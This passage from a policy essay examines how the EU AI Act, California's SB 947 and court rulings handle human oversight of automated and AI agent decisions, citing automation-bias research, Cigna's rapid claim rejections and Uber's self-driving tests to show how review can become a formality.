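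Most of these duties need not slow an agent down. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) treats logs, kill switches and human approval as separate controls, and only human approval makes the agent wait. A recruitment agent with a named supervisor, a complete log and a stop button could process applications for a month without interruption. Compliance with Article 14 would depend on whether the supervisor could really understand and correct the agent's work. The stop button would still be an improvement on the four autonomous products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent.

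None of this applies yet, and the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the relevant chapter, which contain the duties of firms that use these systems as well as those of developers.

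California's SB 947 is closer to requiring approval. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the worker that this happened. If the employer can't corroborate the system's output, it may not use that output for the decision.

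Requiring a person to review each dismissal leaves the rest of the process open to automation. An agent could monitor 10,000 workers all year, score them and draft the dismissal letters, as long as a person reviewed each case before the dismissal. The reviewer can also use the same data as the system. If the system counts an approved absence as a missed shift, a manager who checks only the same attendance record may well confirm the mistake.

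The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes an hour of a manager's time at $80, an employer that considers only this penalty saves money by skipping the check unless the chance of being penalized exceeds 16%. In practice the risk is greater, because the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also sue for punitive damages. The employer then has to show that it complied, which gives it a reason to document each review, but not necessarily to review carefully.

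### Oversight on paper

People who work with a mostly reliable machine tend to accept its output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Those without an automated aid responded to about 97% of the important events, while those with one responded to about 59% of the events it failed to report. When the aid made a recommendation that the other instruments showed to be wrong, volunteers followed it about 65% of the time. The volunteers were students, but professional pilots made similar errors in related work.

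American states generally require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that software at the insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the test didn't match the diagnosis, and that doctors signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests. A doctor had signed each rejection, so an auditor who checked only for human approval would have found it in every case.

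The AI Act mentions automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that developers enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it between developers and the firms that use their systems, and how hard it would be to enforce a duty of awareness. The division matters because the employer decides how many cases a reviewer has to finish in a day. If a doctor has only 1.2 seconds for each case, the developer can display a warning but can't give the doctor more time.

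Courts have sometimes treated decisions as automated even when a person signed off on them. EU data protection law restricts decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A firm therefore can't be sure that having a person approve a decision at the end will satisfy a judge, although these cases reached court only because someone challenged the decision.

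More approvals won't necessarily help, since many Claude Code users stopped reading the requests. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends pausing an agent only for decisions where human judgement changes the outcome. A regulator could also require firms to test their reviewers. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff inspect. An employer could add known mistakes to the cases its managers review and record how many they catch. The technical standards for the AI Act could include such a test, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement gives the standards committee time to publish them.

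### The pull of lighter rules

Concern about cost has already weakened or delayed some of these duties. The EU's amendments aimed to reduce the regulatory burden and solve practical problems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In California, Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025 and called it overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). An earlier version of SB 947 required a reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final law requires only corroboration. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* describes a right for workers to sue, which the final law also omits. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the law because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according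 to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

These changes show that lawmakers respond to costs, but they don't show that firms move to avoid the rules. Moving out of the EU would do little to avoid its rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the AI Act applies to developers anywhere who put systems on the EU market, and the Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim from an importer. A developer can still keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, though its dispute with regulators was mainly about personal data.

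Self-driving cars provide a clearer case of a company moving to a place with lighter rules. In December 2016 Uber began testing its cars in San Francisco without the permit California required, which would have obliged it to report crashes and times when a driver had to take over. California cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, whose governor had publicly welcomed them. The following year Uber cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. In March 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the operator supervising the car from the driver's seat had been looking at her phone instead of the road. They also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

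Arizona suspended the tests, and when Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in each car. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If the law punishes the named supervisor but not the company that designed her job, the company can satisfy a duty of oversight without facing the full consequences of poor oversight.

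Most firms that use agents don't need to move to avoid the strictest duties. SB 947 doesn't cover coding or bookkeeping, and it also exempts some defence and aviation work and lets union contracts waive its rules. The EU's high-risk list doesn't include ordinary software development. The work that agents do most is therefore largely outside these laws, and whether a person checks it depends mainly on contracts, insurance and what each firm expects a mistake to cost.
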